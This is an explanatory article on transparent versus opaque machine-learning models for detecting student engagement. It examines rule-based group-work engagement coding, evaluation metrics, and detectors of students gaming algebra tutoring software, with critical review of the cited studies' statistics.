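# Interpretable machine learning for classroom engagement

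## What engagement models measure and what makes a model transparent

An engagement model is a computer program that estimates how involved a student is in learning. It uses video, speech, wearable sensors or log data (the time-stamped record of what a student does in learning software) to produce a score or an alert for the teacher. Some developers write the conditions for an alert by hand. More often, they collect examples that people have labelled as engaged or disengaged, and a machine-learning algorithm searches for the pattern of inputs that best reproduces those labels. Schools and universities use the results to find students who are becoming disengaged before a failed exam makes it obvious.

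A teacher's dashboard may label a student "disengaged" during a maths lesson because the student has given up on the problem or because the student finished it ten minutes ago. The teacher would respond quite differently in the two cases, so the teacher needs to know why the alert appeared. If the alert comes from a transparent, or interpretable, model, a person can read and check every step from the inputs to the alert. If it comes from an opaque model, such as a large neural network, the calculation involves too many parameters for anyone to follow it, so people often call such a model a black box. Many education researchers prefer transparent models. How far they are right depends partly on the models and partly on what "disengaged" refers to.

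### The parts of engagement

Most researchers start from the three types of engagement described in *School Engagement*, a review by Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris (2004). Behavioural engagement is participation, which includes attending, following the rules, doing the work and asking questions. Emotional engagement covers a student's reactions to teachers, classmates and schoolwork, such as interest, boredom or anxiety. Cognitive engagement is the willingness to put in the thought needed to understand a difficult idea. Each type varies in degree. Cognitive engagement, for example, ranges from simple memorising to planning and monitoring one's own study. The types overlap because definitions of both behavioural and cognitive engagement include effort, although finishing a worksheet and trying to understand it are different kinds of effort.

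A student can be high on one part of engagement and low on another. Fredricks and colleagues describe a 1984 study in which observers judged whether students were on task and researchers interviewed the students afterwards. Some who had looked on task reported that they had not been thinking about the material, while many who had looked off task were trying to connect new ideas with what they already knew. Like those observers, a camera at the front of the room captures only visible behavior.

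Behavioural, emotional and cognitive engagement may also not be the right parts to measure. *Reconceptualizing learning engagement* (2025) reports surveys of university students in engineering and biology courses, 1,176 in a first analysis and 772 in a second that tested its result. The students' answers grouped better by activity (lectures, exams, group projects) than by behavioural and cognitive engagement. The surveys did not cover emotional engagement. If the finding holds, a student may be fully engaged in revising for exams but hardly engaged in lectures, and a single score for the course would describe neither accurately.

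### Traces and labels

Models estimate engagement from indirect signs, such as gaze direction, tone of voice or the time between clicks. Leng, Eyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *EduGage* that learners may look attentive while their minds wander, or show almost no response while they work through something hard. To learn how these signs relate to engagement, a model needs labels, which depend on somebody's judgement. The labels come from the students themselves, from observers or, less directly, from grades.

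Students know their own thoughts best, but asking about their engagement during a lesson interrupts it, and asking afterwards relies on memory. *E3Sense* (2026) adds that retrospective reports cannot pick out changes from one moment to the next. *SetEasy* (2026), a system that assesses engagement to improve classroom seating, gave students a short questionnaire after class and used the mean of their cognitive, emotional and behavioural scores as the true value for the whole session. A student who behaved perfectly but did not think about the lesson would get much the same label as one who was partly engaged in all three ways.

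Leng and colleagues chose a narrower target, the difficulty of paying attention. They had 16 college students watch instructional videos and rate this difficulty at intervals, from 1 to 5, for the preceding minute. They distinguish it from engagement because a student can be absorbed in demanding material and still struggle to pay attention. Their best model's predictions for students it had not been trained on were off by 0.80 points on average, a fairly large error on a five-point scale. They call the estimation "feasible but inherently noisy".

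Observers don't disturb the lesson, but they see only outward behaviour and differ in what they look for. *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement* (Khan, Abedi and Colella, 2022) reviewed 30 datasets built for training engagement models in virtual learning. The labels came from experts, untrained students, crowdworkers or the learners themselves, and very few of the datasets used a scale that psychologists had validated. In one dataset, the observers had no guidance on how to interpret the word "engagement". *OPEN* (2025), which summarises the review, adds that a single label could cover anything from one second to thirty minutes. Two developers who report accuracy on "engagement" may therefore have predicted different things.

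Adding labellers helps only up to a point. For *DIPSER* (2025), a dataset from in-person classes, four experts and the student each rated the student's attention and emotion. Students had to redo their own ratings until these contained at least three changes in attention or emotion, so a student who had felt the same throughout could not record that. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) uses a model to answer yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether the student is using a phone, and sets aside clips where the model's assessment contradicts the human label. This may well remove careless labels, but it may also remove students who look bored while thinking hard, and there is no way to distinguish the two cases from the video.

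Some researchers use grades to check engagement measures taken from logs. *Starting Seatwork Earlier as a Valid Measure of Student Engagement* (2025) takes time-based measures, such as how promptly students start work, from the records of 222 students on one maths program. It tests whether these measures predict learning outcomes and whether they carry over to 818 students on another program. Fredricks and colleagues give two reasons for caution with this kind of check. Teachers often count effort and completed work when they award grades, so part of the correlation between grades and engagement comes from how the grades are awarded. Students may also do well on a test of basic skills simply by doing the work, so such a test is weak evidence of cognitive engagement.

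### When the score describes the lesson

Even trustworthy activity data may reflect the teacher as well as the student. Shreeve, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating teacher effect when modeling student engagement in smart STEM classrooms*, analysed 108 high-school students taking a 19-lesson data science course in five classrooms. A digital platform guided the lessons and recorded what the students did, while a teacher led the class. The time students spent on a lesson and the share they completed differed significantly between teachers. The researchers then used clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar students, to separate more engaged from less engaged students. The clustering improved when they took the teacher into account.

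If a teacher talks through half the activity or stops it early, every student has a low completion figure, and a model with no data about the teacher will classify the whole class as disengaged. The study covered only five classrooms, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a teacher from that of a particular class, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its exact size.

Observation by eye gives a similar picture. Heemskerk and Malmberg (2020), in *Students’ observed engagement in lessons, instructional activities, and learning experiences*, followed 18 pupils of about ten years old in three English primary schools for a week. One observer looked at each child every 30 seconds and noted whether the child was on task, making 14,994 observations over 56 lessons. Pupils were on task 76% of the time when the teacher taught the whole class and 96% of the time when they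 worked one-to-one with the teacher. Most of the variation was within lessons rather than between children, and pupils were on task less often as a lesson went on. The sample was small, and one-to-one work made up only 4% of the observations. Still, a low engagement score at the end of a long whole-class explanation may mostly reflect the activity and its length rather than the pupil.

Transparency alone does not remove this difficulty. With a readable model, the teacher could see that a low completion figure had set off the alert. But the teacher could not see that the lesson had ended early unless lesson length was one of the model's features, the measured inputs from which it calculates.

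### How to score a detector

Developers test a finished model by comparing its output with labels that were not used to train it. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right, but it is very misleading when one kind of case is rare, as is usually true in engagement data. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, used 10,397 clips of log data from algebra software. An expert had marked 708 of them (6.8%) as gaming the system, which means getting through a learning program by guessing or extracting hints instead of learning. Video data has the same problem. DAiSEE is a dataset of ten-second videos of students, and only 4.93% of its test clips fall in the two lowest of its four engagement levels, according to *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Ordinal Engagement Measurement*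 (2025).

Take a round figure of 7 positive clips in every 100. A detector that never fires gets the other 93 right, so it is 93% accurate, and it is useless. Better measures expose it:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class. The silent detector gets 0% of the positive clips and 100% of the negative ones, which averages to 50%, no better than a coin.
- AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A detector that gives every clip the same score cannot rank anything, and it gets 0.5, which is chance.
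- Cohen's kappa is agreement with the human labels beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The formula is kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement one would expect if the detector handed out the same number of flags at random. For the silent detector both are 0.93, so kappa is zero.

Suppose a second detector correctly flags four clips, wrongly flags four others and misses three positives. That makes seven errors, so its accuracy is also 93%, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two detectors. But chance agreement is now 0.08 × 0.07 + 0.92 × 0.93, or about 0.86, so kappa is about 0.50. Balanced accuracy is 76%.

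A model can also have a high AUC and a low kappa, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold the developer sets for an alert. One gaming detector that Pinto and Paquette describe had an AUC of 0.876 and a kappa of 0.376 on the same test clips. It ranked clips well but wrongly flagged many or missed many that it should have flagged.

The kinds of mistakes a model makes matter to a teacher. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, imagine a warning system that predicts exam failure among 1,000 students with 93% accuracy. It misses 20 of the 50 students who fail, and 50 of its 80 warnings go to students who pass. A system that warned nobody would be 95% accurate but would miss all 50 students who fail.

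Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between human coders, which indicates how reliable the labels are. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement. For *Decoding Student Minds* (2025), three trained teaching assistants coded students' engagement and reached a kappa of 0.71. For *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026), two coders sorted 100 learning-software sessions into states such as engaged, off-task and gaming. They agreed on 84 sessions, for a kappa of 0.78.

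These figures are respectable, but the details of the second study are less reassuring. Written rules had marked 21 of those 84 sessions as gaming, and the coders confirmed nine. They classified seven of the other 12 as repeated unsuccessful practice, meaning that the student was trying and failing. Students who are stuck and students who are exploiting the software leave very similar logs, and the teacher with the dashboard was asking about this distinction.

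### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

The most familiar kind of transparent model is the rule-based model, a set of if-then conditions that experts write or an algorithm learns from data. Pinto and Paquette reproduce an example from an earlier model, which has 13 patterns of gaming that its developers wrote with an expert. In the example, a student clicks through the hints to reach the one that gives the answer away, enters a wrong answer, and then enters a similar wrong answer. The model flags any clip that fits this pattern, so the pattern fully explains the flag.

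Short decision trees and small regressions can be readable. A teacher could check a regression with three features by hand, but checking one with five hundred would be impractical. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) disputes the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

The alternative is to keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain individual outputs after training. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for such post-hoc explanations, estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

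An explanation of either sort can be good or bad in two ways that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Intelligibility is how easily the intended reader understands it. A printout of every parameter in a neural network is faithful, but no teacher could use it. Any teacher could understand "the student was looking away", but that explanation would be false if the network had responded to the lighting in the room. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* urges researchers on language software to keep criteria like these separate, because an explanation that people find convincing may still misdescribe the model.

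Pinto and Paquette consider post-hoc explanations weak on this point. The methods they mean use only a model's inputs and outputs, so it is hard to check whether an explanation matches what the model did in between. Different methods also often give different explanations of the same model and input, and a teacher given two such explanations would have no obvious way to choose between them.

### The case for transparent models

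Researchers who favour transparent models in education argue, among other things, that teachers can act on them, a quality called actionability. *AI, Explainable AI and Evaluative AI*, by López-Pernas, Oliveira and colleagues, gives the example of a regression that predicts a student's grade from attendance and participation, which an educator can translate directly into a practical step. Proponents also argue that teachers can correct such models, since someone who can read a rule can notice that it is a bad one. López-Pernas and colleagues consider the ability to scrutinise and refine AI decisions necessary for the technology to serve education's practical and ethical needs.

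Pinto and Paquette observe that the model with 13 patterns consists entirely of those patterns, so an explanation that cites them is necessarily faithful to the model.

López-Pernas and colleagues worry that opacity may stop people from trusting a system, and that people may follow its decisions without knowing whether those decisions are right. Ideally, trust would be calibrated, meaning that people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

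Finally, on accountability, Kieser and colleagues note that two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, require disclosure so that people can understand and challenge automated decisions that affect them. The AI Act classifies most uses of AI in education as high-risk.

López-Pernas and colleagues accept, however, that simple models can predict less well when the relationships in the data are complex, as they often are in education, and that free text and images may call for opaque models. If a readable model misses more of the students who need help, those students are worse off. Rudin, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy.

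### Testing an explanation

Most of these claims are about people as much as models, so inspecting a model is not enough to verify them. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted evaluations into three kinds.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system in real use with its intended users and measures whether they do their task better. One educational example is a homework-hint system, which researchers should judge by whether students score higher on a later test. For an engagement model, researchers would test whether teachers who receive the explanations help more of the right students. This gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive method. As Pinto and Paquette note, it does not directly measure faithfulness.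 A teacher might help students using an explanation that misdescribes the model.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher scores a model on a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as its number of rules, without involving human participants. This costs little, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once experiments have shown that people can understand that kind of model.

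Human-grounded evaluation lies between the two. People take part, but they do a simplified task and need not be teachers. They may be asked which of two explanations is better, but this measures appeal more than understanding. Two stricter tasks check whether a person understands how the model works. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls a model "simulatable" when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

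In forward simulation, the participant gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model would produce, even if the model is wrong about the student. With the hint pattern above, a participant who saw a search for the final hint followed by two similar wrong answers in a new log would predict a flag. A teacher who answered "no flag" because they knew the student was really confused would fail the test, despite being right about the student.

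In counterfactual simulation, the participant also gets the output and has to say what change to the input would alter it. For the same log, one good answer is to make the last attempt correct. The pattern would then no longer fit, and the flag would disappear as long as none of the other twelve patterns matched the clip.

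## Rules that score each student's engagement in group work

Software records when a student clicks through hints, but not when a student listens closely to a classmate. The listening student may also look much the same as one who is daydreaming. To tell the two apart, an observer would check whether anyone in the group is speaking and whether the silent student is watching the speaker. Zhou, Suraworachet and Cukurova (2024) turned this kind of reasoning into written rules in *Harnessing Transparent Learning Analytics for Individualized Support through Auto-detection of Engagement*. They argue that teachers can do more with such rules than with the output of an opaque model.

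The students were postgraduates on a ten-week educational technology course at University College London. Each week, groups of four or five sat round a table with their own laptops or tablets and worked for about an hour on a design project, using the online whiteboard Miro. A camera and a microphone recorded them. The researchers analysed 20 of these sessions, which lasted between 33 and 67 minutes, and collected 76 usable questionnaires that students filled in afterwards.

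### From gaze and speech to a code for each second

The method follows a layered framework from *Zoom lens* (Zhou and Cukurova, 2023), which builds on earlier models, including the one in *What Do You Mean by Collaboration Analytics?* (Martinez-Maldonado et al., 2021). The bottom layer holds what a computer can extract from a recording, such as head position. The top layer holds ideas that nobody can observe directly, such as the quality of a collaboration. The middle holds behaviours that a person in the room could see, which Zhou and Cukurova divide into social signals (who is speaking and where each person is looking), group interactions and individual engagement. Because each layer is worked out from the ones below, a teacher who doubts a score can check the lower layers to see what produced it.

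The 2024 study starts with the social signals. For each second of video, two researchers noted whether each student was looking at another student, a laptop or tablet, a tutor or something else. Their codes agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 1,000 frames, with a kappa of 0.98. Amazon Transcribe, a commercial speech-recognition service, separated the voices on the recording and timed each stretch of speech. The researchers matched the voices to the students by hand.

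The next step is to work out what the group as a whole is doing. The rules use a window of five seconds, so that one stray glance doesn't break up a conversation, and they assign each window to one of seven types of interaction. The exact thresholds appear in an earlier paper on what seem to be the same 20 sessions, by Zhou, Suraworachet and Cukurova (2023), *Detecting non-verbal speech and gaze behaviours with multimodal data and computer vision*. Finally, a table combines the group's interaction with each student's own gaze and speech to give one of three codes. Broadly, a student is active when speaking, semi-active when attending to whatever the group is attending to, and passive otherwise. The rules are short enough to set out almost in full:

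| Group interaction | When it applies | Student who speaks | Silent students who count as semi-active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer discussion | Students talk and over half the group watch the speaker | Active | Those looking at another student |
| Referring and following | One student talks and over half the group look at their laptops | Active | Those looking at a laptop |
| Peer observation | Nobody talks and over half the group look at other students | Does not arise | Those looking at another student |
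| Resource management | Nobody talks and over half the group look at their laptops | Does not arise | Those looking at a laptop |
| Discussion with a tutor | A student talks and over half the group look at the tutor | Active | Those looking at the tutor or the speaker |
| Tutor observation | A tutor explains something and the students listen | Does not arise | Those looking at the tutor |
| No collaboration | None of the above | Passive | None |

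Any other silent student is passive.

Zhou and colleagues give the data for second 314 of a session labelled W9G2, which presumably means week 9, group 2. Of the four students, the first is silent and looking at something other than a classmate, the second is speaking and looking at a classmate, and the third and fourth are silent and looking at a classmate. Under the rules, this moment counts as peer discussion, so the top row applies. The speaker is active, the two who are watching are semi-active, and the student looking away is passive.

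Anyone with the table can check these codes and work out what would change them. The first student would have been coded as semi-active if they had turned to look at the speaker, but still as passive if they had looked at a laptop.

The label for the group is harder to check. The 2023 wording of the rule requires more than one student to be speaking and over half the group to be watching the speaker. In second 314, one student spoke and two out of four watched. The looser description in the 2024 paper needs only one speaker. Both versions may still give the same label here, because the label depends on a five-second window and somebody else may have spoken during the other four seconds, which the paper doesn't print. If only one student spoke in that window, the stricter wording rules out peer discussion, and none of the other interactions fits either. The group would then be labeled "no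 collaboration", and all four students would be passive, including the one who was talking.

The definition of "active" has a similar mismatch. According to the text of the 2024 paper, a student is also active when other students are observing them, but no cell in the table gives a silent student that code. Readers can find these small drafting errors because the rules are written out.

### Drivers and passengers

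The researchers then calculated the share of each session that each student spent in the three states, and used the k-means algorithm to sort the results into two clusters, which they called "drivers" and "passengers". Drivers were active for 31.6% of the time on average, semi-active for 42.5% and passive for 25.9%. For passengers, the averages were 9.1%, 60.0% and 30.9%. Both terms come from earlier research on group work.

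They compared the two clusters using t-tests, which estimate how easily a difference between two averages could arise by chance. The questionnaire answers are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Drivers | Passengers | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own engagement | 3.86 | 3.60 | .021 |
| Engagement of the rest of the group | 4.04 | 3.79 | .033 |
| Behavioural challenges | 1.18 | 2.17 | < .001 |
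| Cognitive challenges | 1.61 | 2.33 | .002 |
| Social and emotional challenges | 1.54 | 2.38 | < .001 |
| Final course score | 2.04 | 1.81 | .042 |

Behavioural challenges included getting others to take part, finishing the work and staying on task, and cognitive ones included understanding the task. The gaps in engagement and final scores were modest, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, while the gap in behavioural challenges was twice that. Passengers also varied much more than drivers in how many problems they reported. Some probably had serious difficulties and others none, so a teacher couldn't assume that a given passenger needed help.

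The paper is inconsistent about which cluster is which, and this must be resolved before the results can count in favour of the rules. The text puts 48 students in the first, more active cluster and 28 in the second, but the results tables list 28 drivers and 48 passengers. If the text is right and the tables swapped the labels, every finding reverses, and the quieter students felt more engaged and scored higher.

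The 2023 paper's breakdown of sessions by type of interaction allows a rough check. On average, the groups spent about 84% of their time in the three types that involve a student talking. If one person talks at a time, the average student in a group of four can be active for at most 21% of the session, and for less in a group of five. The overall average would be 23% with 48 students in the active cluster and 17% with 28. Overlapping speech or absent students could raise the limit a little, but 28, the count in the tables, fits much better, so the mistake is probably in the text.

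The t-tests have a more serious problem, because they assume that every case is a different person. The 2023 paper describes 34 students in seven groups, and *Zoom lens* gives the same number. If both papers use the same sessions, the 76 responses average more than two per student. The problem is worse for the final scores, because each student received only one set of marks for the course. The test compares 72 scores, so at least 38 must be repeats. A student who appeared in three sessions would count three times, and might be a driver in one and a passenger in another.

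The p of .042 for final scores is also one-sided, meaning it counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about .08. If the same gap had come from 34 separate students, split between the clusters in the same proportion, even the one-sided p would be about .12. The evidence that drivers get better marks is therefore weak. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the two engagement results are also one-sided, and the gap in ratings of the rest of the group would not reach the usual .05 threshold in a two-sided test. The gap in behavioural challenges is large enough that it would still be significant after the same crude correction, and I expect it to hold up best in a larger study.

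Even if the statistics were sound, it isn't clear that the two clusters differ in engagement. They were passive for similar shares of the time, 26% against 31%, and differed mainly in that drivers talked and passengers listened. Zhou and colleagues decline to score the three codes as 2, 1 and 0 because they see no way to work out how much a spoken contribution is worth compared with attentive listening. But in their research questions they treat drivers as the students "with higher engagement", which assumes that talking shows more engagement than listening.

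Talking time is also limited, so in a group of five, everyone can listen well at once but not everyone can be a driver. The groups mixed students with different first languages, and the final assessment consisted of a reflective journal and an essay. Fluency in English could therefore lead a student to speak more and write better, even if the student were no more engaged. The rules also take no account of what students say, so a student who spends ten minutes describing a holiday counts as active throughout. According to the 2023 paper, off-topic chat is unlikely to be distinguishable from useful discussion on this evidence.

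### Hand distance and the teacher's control

Zhou and colleagues' first argument for rules is that a feature can predict success and still be useless as advice. Their example comes from *Supervised Machine Learning in Multimodal Learning Analytics for Estimating Success* (2018), in which Spikol, Ruffaldi and colleagues recorded small groups doing projects with physical computing components. The distance between the learners' hands and faces strongly predicted the quality of what they made, but, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a teacher can't simply tell students to put their hands closer together.

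The example is good, but it has little to do with opacity. A rule that flagged every group whose hands were more than 30 centimetres apart would be transparent, but it would not help the teacher. An input helps the teacher when it means something in a classroom, such as whether students are looking at the person speaking, and an opaque model could use that input too. Zhou and colleagues partly accept this, since they ask designers to consider the educational value of what they make transparent as well as transparency itself.

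Zhou and colleagues' second argument, about control, applies more specifically to rules. A machine-learning model's definition of a successful student comes from data about other students, and a teacher who disagrees with it can hardly adjust it. With written rules, educators can decide which behaviours matter, change the rules for a different kind of lesson and ignore a suggestion when they see that it is based on a rule that doesn't fit. Zhou and colleagues accept that rules may be less accurate and suggest combining them with machine learning.

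A teacher can change how engagement is scored by editing one cell of the table. The table rates a silent student who looks at a laptop during a peer discussion as passive. But a teacher may know that one member of each group types up the ideas while the others talk, and may want that cell to read "semi-active". Suppose a group spends a whole session in peer discussion, and one student speaks for 20% of the time, watches the speaker for 47%, types for 27% and looks elsewhere for 6%. Under the original table, this student is active for 20% of the session, semi-active for 47% and passive for 33%. After the change, the figures are 20%, 74% and 6%, and the teacher can see that the difference comes from the 27% spent typing.

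The clustering that follows is much harder to predict. Measured by straight-line distance, the student's original profile is 0.14 from the drivers' average and 0.17 from the passengers', so the student counts as a driver. The new profile is 0.39 from the drivers' average and 0.31 from the passengers'. Giving the student more credit has turned a driver into a passenger, because passengers have more semi-active time. In practice the researchers would rerun the clustering on everyone's new scores, which would shift the averages and might change the result. But no teacher could work out the result from the table. Reporting only the three percentages would avoid the problem.

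A teacher might also want to change the bottom row, where everyone counts as passive when the group isn't collaborating. The researchers reviewed the video and found that students were mainly working on their own at these moments, which is often a sensible way to divide up a project. In the 2023 paper, groups that were more satisfied with their collaboration spent slightly more time in this state than less satisfied groups, with medians of 2.50 and 2.04 seconds per minute.

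That finding is shaky, though, because the researchers ran 84 tests (28 measures for each of three outcomes) and five were significant at the .05 level, when chance alone would produce about four. The only outcome that didn't rely on students' own reports was two educators' ratings of the groups' work, and none of the 28 measures differed significantly between higher-rated and lower-rated groups. The choice of what counts as engagement in the table is therefore based mainly on theories of collaborative learning, with little support so far from the data.

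### What the rules may cost in accuracy

The 2024 study can't show how much less accurate the rules are than an opaque model, because the researchers didn't run one on the same sessions. They also had no expert ratings of the students' engagement, a limitation they acknowledge, so they had no independent label to check either kind of model against. Other researchers have directly measured the loss of accuracy for software that detects gaming.

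The closest thing to a comparison is an earlier study from the same research group, *Modelling collaborative problem-solving competence with transparent learning analytics* (Cukurova, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected about 500 minutes of video from 15 groups of three students working on design problems. OpenPose, a program that locates people's bodies in video, supplied simple measures such as the number of faces on screen and the distance between bodies. The researchers used these measures to build decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees predicted whether students were listening, watching, making something or speaking, and how competent they were at solving problems together.

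The trees had lower accuracy and recall (the share of real cases a model finds) than models in earlier machine-learning work. The researchers thought the loss worthwhile because teachers could see the decision rules. But the trees used only video, while the earlier work used several kinds of data, so it's impossible to tell how much of the shortfall came from using a readable model and how much from using fewer kinds of data.

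In the 2020 study an algorithm found the rules in the data, whereas by 2024 the researchers were writing them from theory. Some of the 2020 rules presumably involved the distance between bodies, which is no easier to act on than the distance between hands. The step through listening and watching was an attempt to deal with this. Zhou and Cukurova trace the three codes to a 2018 framework that classed students as active, semi-active or passive according to behaviour such as having their hands on objects or looking at active classmates.

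Kasparova, Celiktutan and Cukurova (2020), in *Inferring Student Engagement in Collaborative Problem Solving from Visual Cues*, trained an opaque alternative to the rules, a neural network that follows all the members of a group over time. It performed significantly better than a version that treated each student separately. This supports the idea behind the rules, that one student's engagement depends on what the others are doing, but doesn't show whether the rules capture that dependence as well as the network does.

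The rules may lose more accuracy by ignoring what students say than by being simple. Stewart and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect three aspects of collaborative problem solving. The best were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, using the students' language and information about the task. They reached an AUC of 0.86 for building shared knowledge, 0.78 for negotiation and coordination, and 0.79 for keeping the team working well. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues because the labels and students were different. But they suggest that students' words carry useful information, and a rule could use some of it, for example by checking whether a speaker mentions the task.

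### Automating the gaze codes

In the 2024 paper, two people coded gaze by watching video, although the title includes the term "auto-detection". The researchers chose human coding to get more accurate data, and they identified a computer-vision system that could do this instead. That system had an F1 score of 0.675 in a 2023 test on 1,000 frames. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a system's detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

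Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have since raised the score to 0.829 in *Gaze to Insight*. Their system finds each student's head, estimates the point the student is looking at and checks whether it falls on another student or a device. They tested it on about five and a half hours of video from a similar postgraduate course, with 45,446 human judgements of gaze. The system needs no hand-labelled gaze data for training, which makes it much easier to use in a new classroom.

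The overall score of 0.829 averages over large differences between gaze targets. Precision and recall were both about 0.89 for gaze at laptops, a little over 0.7 for gaze at other students, and 0.36 and 0.46 for everything else. The average weights each target by how often it occurs, so it could be 0.829 only if laptops were by far the most common target, but the paper's table of counts shows that other students were. The human coders also agreed less than in the earlier study, with a kappa of 0.78, so some of the system's apparent errors may be cases where people would disagree.

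The rules rely on the distinctions that the system makes least accurately. In a peer discussion, mistaking a look at a classmate for a look at a laptop changes a student from semi-active to passive. Liang and colleagues also have no separate category for looking at a tutor, which two of the seven group interactions depend on, so the 2024 rules could not run on this output without changes. An automated version would show how it got from gaze codes to engagement levels, but not how it assigned the gaze codes. A teacher might read that a student was passive because they looked away during a discussion. That would describe the rule accurately, but the student might have been watching the speaker all along, and the teacher would have to check the video to find out.

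No teacher used the output in the 2024 study. Zhou and colleagues planned to design the feedback with students and to evaluate it with both students and teachers. Two years later, Liang and colleagues still describe feedback as a possibility, such as a summary of each student's gaze sent to the instructor minutes after a session, or a signal when group members suddenly stop looking at one another.

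The closest evidence from real users concerns ZoomSense, a tool that displays speaking time and turn-taking in online meetings. According to Zhou and colleagues' review, the tool made students more aware of one another's contributions, but they could easily game it because it didn't analyse what they said. Teachers who tried a version of it found that it helped them understand what groups were doing, but they were concerned that they couldn't see how its algorithms worked.

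## Detecting students who game tutoring software

The group-work rules were not compared with any other model on the same sessions, so nobody knows whether making them readable made them less accurate. Detectors of gaming the system are easier to compare, because since 2008 researchers have built several from one set of labelled log data. These range from a short list of written rules to a statistical model that is hard to follow.

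Detecting gaming is useful to teachers because gaming is linked to poor learning, and interventions aimed at it have reduced it and improved learning, according to studies cited in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*. A student who guesses through a problem set is behaviourally disengaged, but according to *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), researchers still largely don't know whether such students are also cognitively disengaged. In one theory, gaming is an extreme form of self-regulated learning, in which students manage their own effort.

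### From an expert's reasoning to 13 patterns

The data come from 59 students who used Cognitive Tutor Algebra for a whole school year. The program splits algebra problems into steps, marks each step immediately and gives increasingly specific hints on request. *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models* (Paquette, Baker and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers cut the logs into clips of at least five actions, where an action is an answer or a request for help. If a clip lasted less than 20 seconds, they kept adding the next five actions until it lasted at least that long.

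The expert Adriana de Carvalho read the 10,397 clips as "text replays" and marked 708 of them as gaming. A text replay lists the time of each action, the step the student was working on, what the student typed and whether it was right.

Paquette, de Carvalho and Baker then tried to work out how de Carvalho had been deciding whether a clip showed gaming. The analyst coded clips alongside de Carvalho, who thought aloud, and asked follow-up questions. De Carvalho first interpreted single actions, for example reading a very short pause before an answer as a guess, and then looked for suspicious sequences of these interpretations. The researchers wrote down 19 interpretations, which they called constituents, and combined them into 13 patterns of two to four actions. The model flags a clip if it contains any of these patterns.

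One of them is the pattern already described, a search for the final hint followed by two similar wrong answers. Suppose the right answer to a step is 40. A student clicks rapidly through the hints, types 30, and then types 31. All five conditions hold (a help request, a search for the final hint, a wrong answer, a second wrong answer, and similarity between the two), so the model flags the clip. If the student had asked for another hint between 30 and 31, the pattern would not match, because the help request and the two wrong answers have to be consecutive. The pattern would still match if the student had typed 31 after noticing an arithmetic slip, because nothing in the log separates that student from one who is guessing.

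In another pattern, a student gets one step wrong and quickly enters the same answer in a different step. This is easier to defend as evidence of gaming, since a student who understood the problem would rarely expect the same answer to fit both steps.

### Four detectors and their scores

Pinto and Paquette collect results from three earlier detectors and add a fourth, a neural network designed to be readable. Each score below comes from clips that the developers did not use for training.

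| Detector | Basis for a flag | Kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early machine-learned model | Statistical regularities in the logs | 0.218 | 0.691 |
| Expert rules | Any of 13 written patterns | 0.330 | Not available |
| Hybrid model | Combined score from expert-informed features | 0.376 | 0.876 |
| Constrained neural network | Any of 132 learned patterns | 0.319 | 0.847 |

The written rules were more transparent than the early model and also more accurate, scoring 0.11 higher on kappa. Paquette and Baker compared the first three detectors in 2019 and, according to Pinto and Paquette, judged the early model the least interpretable and the least accurate. Its advantage was that it took far less work to build.

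The hybrid's kappa was 0.046 higher than that of the rules. Its developers had an algorithm generate large numbers of new patterns from the expert's constituents and keep the ones that best detected gaming. They then combined the features using naive Bayes, a method that starts from the overall share of gaming clips and shifts the odds for each feature it finds. In the version that Paquette and colleagues describe, one half of the model uses 22 features and the other half uses six. The hybrid is fairly transparent, since a person could recompute a score by hand, but the reason for a flag would be a sum of many small adjustments. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because a kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.04 with the number of gaming clips in the test set.

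The rules' second weakness, which kappa doesn't measure, is that they only label a clip as gaming or not, so Paquette and colleagues could not calculate an AUC for them. The hybrid can rank clips, so a teacher with time to talk to three students could see which three clips look most like gaming.

None of the four detectors is accurate enough to justify accusing a student. Pinto and Paquette report that 30.7% of the rules' flags were correct and that the rules found 52.8% of the gaming clips. For the network, the figures were 32.4% and 42.2%. Its scores imply that it flagged about 176 of its 2,170 test clips, of which about 57 were gaming, and missed another 78 gaming clips. Its accuracy was 90.9%, which is lower than the 94% a detector would get by never flagging a clip.

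De Carvalho supplied both the labels and the reasoning behind the rules, but the rules agree only moderately with those labels. In earlier training, de Carvalho and another expert had agreed with a kappa above 0.6. The 13 patterns evidently don't capture all of de Carvalho's judgement.

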